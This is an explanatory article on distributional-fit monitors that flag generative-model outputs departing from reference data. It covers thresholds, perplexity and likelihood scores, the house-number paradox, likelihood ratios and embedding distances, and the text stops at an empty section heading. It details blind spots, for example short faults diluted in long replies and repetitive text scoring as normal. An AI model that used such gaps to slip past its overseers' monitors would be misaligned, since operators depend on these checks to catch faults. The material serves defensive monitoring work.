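# Distributional-fit monitors for generative models: how they detect drift from training data, and why they raise false alarms or miss real change

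## What does a distributional-fit monitor compare?

A generative model is a program trained on a large number of examples to produce text, images or other material. A distributional-fit monitor is a second program that compares each output, or a batch of outputs, with a collection of examples that represent normal output, and raises an alarm when the match is poor. Operators use these monitors because nobody can read everything a busy model produces, and because a list of known faults doesn't include those nobody has seen yet. Most of the research appears under other names, namely out-of-distribution detection, anomaly detection, drift detection and change-point detection.

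A distribution describes every outcome a process can produce and how likely each one is. For a die, it is the six faces and their probabilities. A sample is a finite record of actual outcomes, such as a list of fifty throws. Nobody can write down the distribution of a language model's replies, so a monitor compares a sample of normal replies with a sample of new ones and estimates whether the same process could plausibly have produced both.

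### The chain from reference set to review

In an invented example, a travel company's assistant writes 100,000 replies a day to questions about bookings, fares and refunds. Its monitor is a chain of five parts: a reference set, a score, a threshold, an alarm and a review.

The reference set is the collection that stands for normal. Here it holds 50,000 replies that the company's staff read and approved in March.

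The monitor computes a score for each new reply, and the score rises as the match with the reference set gets worse. Many monitors start by using a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The monitor can then measure the distance between texts. A reply about a delayed train to Lyon is close to other replies about delays, while a soup recipe is far from everything in the reference set.

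The monitor raises an alarm when a reply scores above a set value, called the threshold. To choose the threshold, the company scores another 10,000 approved replies that it kept out of the reference set (a calibration set) and picks the value that only 1% of them exceed. Any reply that scores below the threshold lies inside the training envelope, the region the monitor accepts. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 1% rule in its main tests.

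The alarm is the system's response to a high score. The system may block the reply, or let it through and send the conversation to a person for review. The reviewer decides whether the reply was wrong, merely odd, or a sign that the reference set is out of date. As Feng and colleagues suggest, developers can add harmless oddities to the reference data so that similar replies pass next time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review of monitoring for autonomous vehicles and robots, treats the plan for answering alerts as part of deployment. The plan specifies the immediate action, how to assess the alert and how to fix what caused it.

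Two numbers describe how the chain performs at a given threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of normal replies that the monitor flags. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 normal replies produce about 1,000 false alarms. Recall is the share of replies deserving a flag that the monitor flags. If 50 replies deserve a flag and the monitor flags 20 of them, recall is 40%. Lowering the threshold can raise recall, but it also tends to raise the false alarm rate.

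Researchers often report a third number, AUROC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal reply scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If every abnormal reply scored higher than exactly 95% of the normal ones, the AUROC would be 0.95, but a threshold set at the 1% false alarm rate would catch none of the abnormal replies.

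### Three things that "the training data" can mean

The pretraining corpus is the vast body of text that a language model first learns to predict. Post-training data is a much narrower set of conversations and judgements that developers then use to turn the model into an assistant. A frozen set of approved outputs, like the travel company's 50,000 replies, may not have been used in training. A monitor can use any of these as its reference set, and the choice will affect when it raises an alarm.

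If the assistant answers a question about a lost suitcase in rhyming couplets, the monitor flags the reply because none of the approved replies contain verse. The same reply would be unremarkable compared with the pretraining corpus, which is full of verse, or the post-training data, which probably includes requests for poems. Conversely, a line of fare codes and rebooking references is improbable compared with ordinary web text but appears in one in ten approved replies.

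Feng and colleagues faced this choice when they built their benchmark. Existing safety classifiers have already been trained on so many known failures that finding a new kind to test them with would be a research project in itself. The researchers therefore trained their own monitors on restricted post-training data, made up of about 534,000 general instruction-following examples and about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its safety training), insecure code and extreme flattery. Some of these still occur in the pretraining corpus, which the researchers accept because they hold that models acquire most of their safety behaviour in post-training. That is reasonable, but it means that "out-of-distribution" (OOD), the standard term for something drawn from a different distribution than the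 reference set, is meaningful only once that set is specified.

Even then, the boundary of the distribution is unclear. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened a set of test photographs step by step and measured an image classifier's accuracy, which fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no clear step at which the photographs leave the original distribution. Guérin and colleagues conclude that, strictly, only the training examples themselves are certain to be in it.

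A reference set can also cover less than the system is meant to handle. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for Europe. A Chinese road sign is outside the conditions the car was designed for, while a rare European sign is within them but may be nearly absent from the training images. Similarly, the travel company's assistant should answer a question about taking a wheelchair on a night ferry. If no approved reply covers that question, the alarm is caused by a gap in the collection rather than a fault in the assistant's reply.

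### One odd reply, or a change in the stream

So far the monitor has scored replies one at a time, but it can also compare a whole day's replies with the reference set. *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for the DataEval software library, uses "OOD detection" for scoring a single item and "drift detection" for testing a batch. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of the outputs. DataEval recommends running both, since a batch can pass its test while containing a few real anomalies, too few to affect the result. For example, the test could easily miss forty garbled replies among 100,000.

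On August 25, 2025, a faulty server configuration at Anthropic began to give high probability to words and characters that should almost never have appeared. Some people who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. One such reply is enough evidence of a fault on its own. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company's evaluations missed the degradation that users were reporting from this and two other bugs, partly because the model often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

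The other case is from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which describes a growing habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. One "little goblin" in a reply is harmless, and a reviewer would have no reason to object to it. The change can be detected only by counting the words over many replies and comparing the result with an earlier count.

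### A change in the model, or in what users ask

A shift in the stream does not reveal its own cause. The chance of seeing a given reply depends on what people ask and on how the model answers:

P(reply) = Σ P(request) × P(reply | request),

where the sum runs over all possible requests. A monitor that scores only outputs has access to the left-hand side. Suppose a storm grounds flights and refund questions go from 10% of the travel company's traffic to 40%. Refund replies roughly quadruple, although the assistant treats each question exactly as it did the week before.

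Changes in what users ask are a common source of false alarms, but they can also accompany a real drop in performance. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, found that even moderate shifts in users' requests went along with an average performance loss of 73%. Other things between the user and the reply can change too. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the documents a system looks up, its tools, user feedback, and its refusal policy.

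One remedy is to hold the requests still. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes running consecutive versions of a system on the same stored set of requests and measuring

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

the share of requests x for which version t and version t+1 choose different kinds of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a person. If the travel company replays 2,000 requests and 60 outcomes differ, D is 3%, and no change among customers can explain it. Language models can respond differently to the same request twice, so the company would also need to replay the old version against itself to learn how much of the 3% is chance. The measure has a blind spot that *RADE* acknowledges: it misses a change in what an answer contains. A reply with the correct refund rule and a reply with an invented one both count as "answer".

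OpenAI found the cause of its goblin mentions by comparing ChatGPT's responses across personalities. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, whereas an internet trend should have shown up more evenly. OpenAI traced the mentions to a training reward for that personality, which favoured outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. At Anthropic, the stray characters came from the software that serves the model. In that case neither the users nor the trained model had changed, so "a change in the model" has to include changes anywhere in the system that produces the reply.

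### Unusual and harmful are separate questions

A reply can be usual or unusual, and it can be harmless or harmful. All four combinations occur.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A correct departure time in the company's normal wording | A wrong refund rule in the company's normal wording |
| **Unusual** | A correct and polite reply in Swahili, from an assistant whose approved replies are all in English | Instructions for altering the date on a visa |

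The wrong refund rule has a real counterpart. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The tribunal received no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the case may not involve a generative model. It still shows that a wrong answer can be polite, on topic, and no more unusual in its wording than a correct one.

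A distributional-fit monitor measures only whether a reply is usual. To estimate whether a reply is harmful, developers train a classifier called a guard model on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, but this classifier can fail on kinds of harm missing from those examples. Feng and colleagues therefore run the two side by side, which modestly improves recall. Their benchmark also includes harmless conversations in Swahili to count the alarms caused by unfamiliarity alone.

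Computer security researchers have long treated "unusual" as a stand-in for "harmful." Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, trace this to a 1987 paper in which Dorothy Denning reasoned that breaking into a system involves abnormal use of it. They say later researchers added the converse, that abnormal use is probably an attack. Gates and Taylor doubt both claims for networks, where attackers can hide in ordinary traffic and harmless traffic is often unusual. They also point out that what counts as "malicious" depends on local policy. File sharing may break the rules at a military site and be routine at a university. Similarly, a reply that offers a 20% discount may be fine at one travel company and a costly mistake at another, and data on how often assistants offer discounts can't be used to tell which.

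Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) defend this idea in *Trust The Typical*. They build a monitor from about 40,000 safe examples and no harmful ones, and treat any marked departure from those examples as a potential threat. They argue that an adversarial prompt has to depart from ordinary language to exploit a model's weaknesses. This is somewhat persuasive for deliberate attacks, but Moffatt's question wasn't an attack, and the bad answer didn't require unusual language. The harmful texts in their tests also came from different datasets than the safe ones, so topic and style may have differed too.

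Guérin and colleagues tested how far this stand-in can fail for image classifiers, using wrong labels in place of the table's harm. They simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejects every image from outside the reference distribution and accepts every image from inside it, across 27 sets of OOD images and two network designs. Even when the OOD images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on images from inside the reference distribution. When the OOD images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, it caught a smaller share of errors and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Better OOD detection cannot fix this, because the simulated detector was already perfect. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature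 review, finds the same gap in practice, with current methods better at detecting visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

### What researchers call these tasks

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes definitions for several terms that researchers use inconsistently. In its scheme, anomaly detection looks for departures from a predefined normality. Novelty detection looks for new categories to learn from, without presuming error or malice. Outlier detection has no separate training stage and finds the unusual items in an existing collection. Open set recognition sorts familiar items into their classes and rejects unfamiliar ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a term that dates from 2017, largely overlaps with open set recognition.

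Other authors distinguish anomalies, novelties and outliers differently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives an example in which horses are the normal class. A zebra is then an anomaly, a new breed of horse is a novelty, and an outlier is an improbable example from the normal class's distribution. The survey also notes that some studies use these terms interchangeably. Hodge and colleagues use OOD detection as the umbrella term.

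Monitoring a stream for changes in distribution is usually called drift detection or change-point detection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* describes the simplest version of the change-point problem, in which observations follow one distribution, F₀, until an unknown time κ, and another, F₁, after it. The goal is to detect the change as quickly as possible while limiting false alarms.

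## How is an output scored by its probability, and when does the score mislead?

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A monitor can run a finished reply through a language model, look up the probability of each token in the reply, and use these probabilities as a score. The surprise of a token with probability p is −log p, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9 nats.

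Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the N tokens of the reply:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

Suppose the travel company's assistant answers "Your train leaves at noon", and the five words are tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Their surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.06, so the perplexity is e^1.06, or about 2.9. This is equivalent to choosing among 2.9 equally likely tokens at every step. If the last word were "soup", with a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity would be 18. If it were "midnight", also with a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would still be 2.9, regardless of which time is correct.

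The company should compute these probabilities with a separate model trained on the approved replies, not with the assistant itself. The assistant generates tokens that are probable under its own model, so its replies would nearly always have low perplexity, and a fault in the assistant could distort the scores too.

### A few strange tokens in a long reply

Averaging hides short faults. Take a reply of 500 tokens with an average surprise of 2 nats, and replace ten of the tokens with ten that have a surprise of 8 nats each, perhaps a fragment in another language. The average becomes

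(490 × 2 + 10 × 8) / 500 = 2.12 nats,

and the perplexity goes from 7.4 to 8.3. If the averages of approved replies vary around 2 nats with a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate is at about 2.47 nats. The reply would need 39 of the strange tokens to reach it. In a reply of 50 tokens, the same ten would lift the average to 3.2 and set off the alarm. Feng and colleagues observed this kind of dilution in their tests of language-model monitors.

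The monitor could instead score the most surprising stretch of ten tokens. But booking references, surnames and place names also produce short runs of high surprise, so the company would have to raise the threshold, probably losing much of the gain.

A fault can also make a reply too predictable. If the assistant repeats "please contact support" forty times, each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, and the perplexity falls towards 1. A monitor that flags only high perplexity will accept this reply.

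### The house-number paradox

The idea of rejecting items to which a model assigns low probability goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Researchers usually state it in terms of likelihood, the probability (or, for continuous data, the probability density) that a model assigns to an item. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on image models and got an unexpected result.

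Nalisnick et al. trained Glow, a model that turns random noise into images through a chain of reversible steps, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed likelihoods for CIFAR-10 photographs held back from training and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house number a likelihood about 2^3,300 times that of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on.

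The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images could not explain this. The researchers found the same reversal in two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder (VAE). PixelCNN generates an image value by value, much as a language model generates text. A VAE compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported the reversal in the same month.

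Flipping the sign of the score would not solve the problem, because the reversal occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood. It was also puzzling that the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though it gave house numbers a high likelihood.

### Why the most probable output is not a typical one

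Density is probability per unit of volume, so the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density. In many dimensions, volume can matter far more than density.

If you draw 1,000 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and use them as the coordinates of a point, the probability density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is 0. But the squared distance from the centre is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000, and the distance is close to √1,000, or 31.6. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 29 and 34 from the centre. The density at the centre is e^500 times the density at a distance of 31.6, yet samples practically never land near the centre because there is so little volume there, since halving the radius of a ball in 1,000 dimensions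 divides its volume by 2^1,000.

The typical set is the region where nearly all samples fall. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that the house numbers lie outside it, in a region of high density but negligible probability. They cite an earlier result with a model of clothing pictures, in which a completely black image had the highest density of all the images tested, but the model never generated one.

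Text consists of discrete tokens and has probabilities instead of densities, but the same thing happens. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, which is about 10^70 times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Nobody will see it, because so many more sequences have roughly 600 heads. The reply that repeats "please contact support" is like the run of heads.

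Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give an equation that covers both cases. If new outputs come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P is

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P) − H(Q).

The first term on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the model. The second, the entropy, measures how varied the outputs of Q are. Outputs from the wrong distribution have the larger divergence, but their average surprise can still be lower if they are much less varied. For example, suppose the model perfectly matches a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. That coin's flips have a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 0.67 nats per flip, so their average surprise is 0.67. A coin that always lands heads has a divergence of 0.51 and an entropy of 0, so its average surprise is only 0.51, even though it is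 the wrong coin.

House numbers are less varied than photographs of frogs and trucks, so this explanation is plausible, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem admit it may be incomplete. If the model were perfect and no image could belong to both collections, the divergence would be infinite and the house numbers would have zero likelihood. So the misleading scores probably come partly from models that fit their data imperfectly.

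### Flagging outputs that are too probable

If normal outputs have a characteristic level of surprise, a monitor can flag departures in either direction. The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues does this for a batch of M items:

T = | (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |,

where H is the average surprise over the training set. To set the threshold, the researchers draw many random batches from held-out normal images, compute T for each, and take the value that 99% of the batches stay below.

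With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the typicality test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. An ordinary t-test on the likelihoods did as well, flagging 44% and 100%. The improvement therefore probably comes from checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, rather than from typicality itself.

The test is less useful to a monitor that has to judge replies one at a time. It also fails when abnormal items have a normal level of surprise. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 images were almost the same as for faces, so no threshold could separate the two. Because T depends only on an average, a batch can also pass when half of it is too surprising and half is too predictable.

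Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, which is that a typicality test depends on what we choose to measure. In the Gaussian example, the centre is atypical if we measure a point's distance from the centre. But we could equally measure the average of the point's coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every sample and exactly 0 at the centre, so the centre would be typical. Choosing log-likelihood can be justified by information theory, but it brings back the dependence on density that the test was supposed to avoid.

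### Dividing by a second model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied the problem using bacterial DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Most bacteria are still unknown, so a program that identifies bacteria from DNA should flag sequences that come from new ones. They trained a model on 250-letter sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, then tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The model predicts each letter from the ones before it, as a language model predicts tokens. Plain likelihood separated the known bacteria from the new ones with an AUROC of only 0.626.

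The likelihood turned out to depend heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which differs widely between bacteria and has little to do with the patterns that identify a class. To remove this influence, Ren and colleagues train a second, "background" model on the same data after replacing some of the letters at random, typically 10% to 20% of them. The replacements destroy the specific patterns and leave the general composition roughly intact. The score compares the two models. Written so that a higher value means a worse fit, it is

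S(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x).

Anything that is equally hard for both models to predict cancels out. In the travel company's case, a random booking reference would add about the same surprise under either model, so it would barely change the score.

The ratio raised the AUROC for bacteria to 0.755, but the false alarm rate was still 47% at a recall of 80%. The improvement was far larger on images. For a PixelCNN-type model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

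The method's weak point is the background model, which has to capture the general composition as well as the main model does while missing the specific patterns. The right amount of random replacement depends on the data. Ren and colleagues tuned this amount on other abnormal examples, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They also show that simulated examples can be used for tuning, but an operator can't be sure that these will resemble the next real fault.

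### Subtracting the complexity of the input

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, use a file compressor instead of training a background model. They had noticed that simple images get high likelihoods almost regardless of content. In one experiment, they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single flat colour. The likelihood under a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose at every step. Across their image collections, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10.

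Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the surprise, both in bits per dimension:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Suppose a normal photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5 under the compressor, for a score of −1.5. A house number takes 2.4 bits under the model and 3.2 under the compressor, for a score of −0.8. The house number now has the higher score, as it should. The compressor is in effect a background model for images in general, so this score is another likelihood ratio. In terms of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's equation, ratios help because the entropy H(Q) appears in both averages and cancels.

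For Glow, the correction raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, and on flat-coloured images from 0.024 to 1.000. It helped much less with images about as complex as the training data. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs, the AUROC was 0.736 with Glow and 0.535, barely better than chance, with a PixelCNN-type model. Serrà and colleagues suggest that text compressors could provide the same correction for text. The endlessly repeated "please contact support" compresses to almost nothing, so the correction would remove its advantage.

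### Counting the directions in which an output can vary

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for why some regions have high density but negligible probability. A model in three dimensions might put 99% of its probability on a thin flat sheet and 1% on a separate needle. The sheet is 1 unit wide in two directions and 0.001 thick. The needle is 1 unit long and 0.001 thick in the other two directions. Because the needle takes up so little volume, its density is about ten times that of the sheet, though only one sample in a hundred will come from it. An even thinner needle could keep a high density while its share of the samples shrinks to practically nothing.

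The sheet has two directions in which a point can move without leaving it, and the needle has one. This number is the local intrinsic dimension. Kamkari and colleagues propose that simple images lie on something like the needle, and they estimate the dimension around an image from the trained model itself. For a model like Glow, they count the directions in which a small change to the input noise noticeably changes the image. They then use two thresholds and flag x if

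log p(x) < a or LID(x) < b.

An image passes only if both its likelihood and its local dimension are high. The table compares the AUROC of this rule with that of the earlier repairs on the same Glow-type models. The last column is an "easy" case, where plain likelihood already works.

| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on faces | Trained on house numbers, tested on CIFAR-10 |
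|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 |
| Two thresholds | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 |

In the last column, both earlier corrections worsen a nearly perfect score, which suggests that researchers had fitted them to the well-known failures. An operator who doesn't know what the next fault will look like can't know whether to turn such a correction on.

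The two-threshold rule avoids that damage. For a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.064 to 0.944. But the reported AUROCs are somewhat higher than the rule would achieve in use. Kamkari and colleagues calculate them with the best pair of thresholds at each false alarm rate, and finding that pair requires abnormal examples, while an operator would have to fix a and b beforehand. The rule also depends on estimates of local dimension that the researchers can so far compute only for Glow-type models and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps.

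Repairs don't transfer well between kinds of model either. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that the ratio and the complexity correction work poorly on VAEs, whose likelihoods differ less from one collection to another. Their own score takes the short code that the VAE computes for an image, searches for the best possible code for that image, and measures how much the likelihood improves:

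LR(x) = L(x, best code) − L(x, computed code).

The computed code is already close to the best one for familiar images, so the improvement is small. For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.161 to 0.876. However, the monitor has to run a separate optimisation for every image it scores.

### A perfect density is not enough

A more accurate model will not necessarily prevent misleading scores. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that a monitor can rank outputs in the wrong order even when the model's density is exactly right everywhere.

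Their premise is that converting an item from one format to another, without losing any information, should not change whether it counts as abnormal. Density does change under such a conversion. If z = f(x), then in one dimension

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

Stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density. (In several dimensions, the divisor is the factor by which f changes volume.)

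Suppose x is a number between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so 0.1 looks like the anomaly. If we store x² instead of x, the density is divided by the slope of x², which is 2x, so it becomes 1 everywhere and neither value stands out. If we store x³, the density becomes 2x/(3x²), which is 0.74 for the old 0.9 and 6.7 for the old 0.1. The ranking has reversed, even though x can be recovered exactly from either x² or x³.

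Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, any continuous distribution can be reversibly converted into one with a completely flat density. Every item then gets the same density score, so the typicality test accepts everything. Another conversion can give the items almost any chosen densities. In two or more dimensions, a conversion can even swap the densities of one normal and one abnormal item while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

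Le Lan and Dinh concede that nobody stores images in coordinates chosen to defeat a monitor, but they reply that cameras and image software transform pictures in many ways that nobody chose with anomaly detection in mind. Kamkari and colleagues object on different grounds that the distributions of normal and abnormal images may not overlap at all. A perfect model would then give every abnormal image a density of zero, which stays zero in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the distributions are ever completely separate, since even slight random noise in the images makes them overlap.

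The proof shows that density scores are not guaranteed to work, but it does not predict how often they fail. Success with one representation of the data is therefore weak evidence of success with another.

The proof doesn't apply directly to text, because a reversible transformation of discrete items doesn't change their probabilities. But Le Lan and Dinh point out that someone still has to decide what counts as one item. If a correct answer can be phrased in 1,000 equally likely ways, each phrasing has a thousandth of the answer's total probability, which adds 6.9 nats of surprise even when the answer's content is certain. Perplexity also depends on how the software splits text into tokens. A phrase with a total surprise of 12 nats has a perplexity of 20 if it is split into four tokens and 7.4 if it is split into six.

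A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But choosing the second density means making an explicit guess about the distribution abnormal items come from.

### "Is this improbable?" and "did this come from elsewhere?"

Li and colleagues argue that this guess is unavoidable, because a density answers a different question from the one the monitor is for. A monitor should estimate the probability that x came from some other source. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio

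p(x | OOD) / p(x),

and p(x) alone is only its denominator.

In their example, normal data come from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and abnormal data come from N(2,1). The monitor's model is N(μ,1), and it flags values with a low density. The most accurate model has μ = 0, so the monitor flags values far from 0 on either side, including −3, even though −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under the normal source as under the abnormal one. A model with μ far below zero fits the data badly, but its density falls steadily as values increase across the data. Larger values therefore get worse scores, which is the best possible ranking here. The AUROC is 0.855 for the accurate model and approaches 0.921 as μ goes to minus infinity.

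The example correctly shows that a better fit to normal data need not improve detection, but it doesn't show that an operator should prefer bad models. If the abnormal data came from N(−2,1) instead, the accurate model would still have an AUROC of 0.855, while the AUROC of the model that did so well before would drop to 0.079. The accurate model is the safer choice when the operator doesn't know which side the anomalies will come from.

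Li and colleagues found the same thing in larger models. They trained a series of Glow-like models on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the worst fit detected poorly, but beyond a certain point, models with a better fit had a lower AUROC. They also tested the Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model trained on about a thousand categories of photographs, using its training loss as the score. It did fairly well at detecting photographs of plants and animals from another collection, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. When they added noise to the texture pictures, the model often restored them accurately, although it had never been trained on them. A model that has learned to handle images in general may give low surprise to kinds of images it was not trained on.

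An accurate model also learns distinctions that are irrelevant to the monitor's purpose. Li and colleagues imagine a reference set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and an accurate model scores every dog as a worse fit than every cat. A monitor meant to notice horses would do better to model only the categories "dog" and "cat". Li and colleagues therefore recommend a coarser representation that keeps only the relevant differences, though they also criticize distances measured between a network's internal features. The travel company would have to decide, based on which faults it wants to find, whether a reply's wording should count or only its topic and the fare rule it states.

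## How is an output scored by its distance from training examples?

A distance-based monitor gives an output a high score if its embedding lies far from the embeddings of the reference set. The monitor first embeds every reference example, then either computes summary statistics of the embeddings or keeps them all. It embeds each new output with the same network and measures the distance from that embedding to the stored embeddings or to the distribution described by their statistics.

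The embedding determines which differences between an output and the training examples affect the distance. A good embedding places different phrasings of the same answer close together, so the distance score, unlike perplexity, doesn't penalise an answer for having many possible wordings.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), Ren, Luo and colleagues applied these steps to a model that summarises news articles. The model represents each token it writes as a list of numbers, and the researchers averaged these lists across the summary to get one embedding. As with perplexity, averaging can hide a short fault in a long output.

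### Distance from the centre

The simplest description of a cloud is its centre μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction and which coordinates rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance of an embedding z is

d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is found by dividing each coordinate's deviation from the mean by its standard deviation, then taking the square root of the sum of the squared results. Suppose the approved replies have two-number embeddings centred on (0, 0), with standard deviations of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. A reply at (3, 0) scores 3/2 = 1.5, and a reply at (0, 1.5) scores 1.5/0.5 = 3. The second reply scores higher, even though it is half as far from the centre, because approved replies rarely vary that much vertically.

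The score also depends on the correlation between coordinates. If both coordinates have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a reply at (1, 1) scores 1.03 and a reply at (1, −1) scores 4.47. The second reply scores higher because approved replies almost never combine a high value of one coordinate with a low value of the other, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

For a Gaussian cloud, the negative log density of an embedding, −log p(z), equals half its squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so ranking outputs by this distance is the same as ranking them by density. The centre of the cloud therefore gets the best possible score, even if no training examples lie near it. Ganguly and colleagues found that 10,000 embeddings of safe text, each with 1,024 numbers, formed a hollow shell around their mean.

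Even so, the distance worked far better than perplexity in Ren and colleagues' tests. They trained the summariser on BBC articles and gave it material from other sources. They also tested an English-to-French translation model. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing outputs on unfamiliar material from outputs on familiar material.

| Unfamiliar material | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
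|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Summaries of forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Translations of IT texts | 0.343 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Translations of legal texts | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.355 |

One common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". A model can assign high probability to a stock phrase like this even when it is far from any real summary of a news story.

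The relative distance in the last column subtracts the squared distance to a second, "background" cloud:

S(z) = d²(z; training) − d²(z; background).

For the summariser, the background cloud came from the model's own summaries of ordinary web pages. The subtraction works like the likelihood ratio for bacteria. A positive score means the output fits the background better than it fits the training data.

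The legal texts shared more single words with the translator's training data than any other test set did, which may explain why no method detected that they were unfamiliar.

### Distance from the nearest examples

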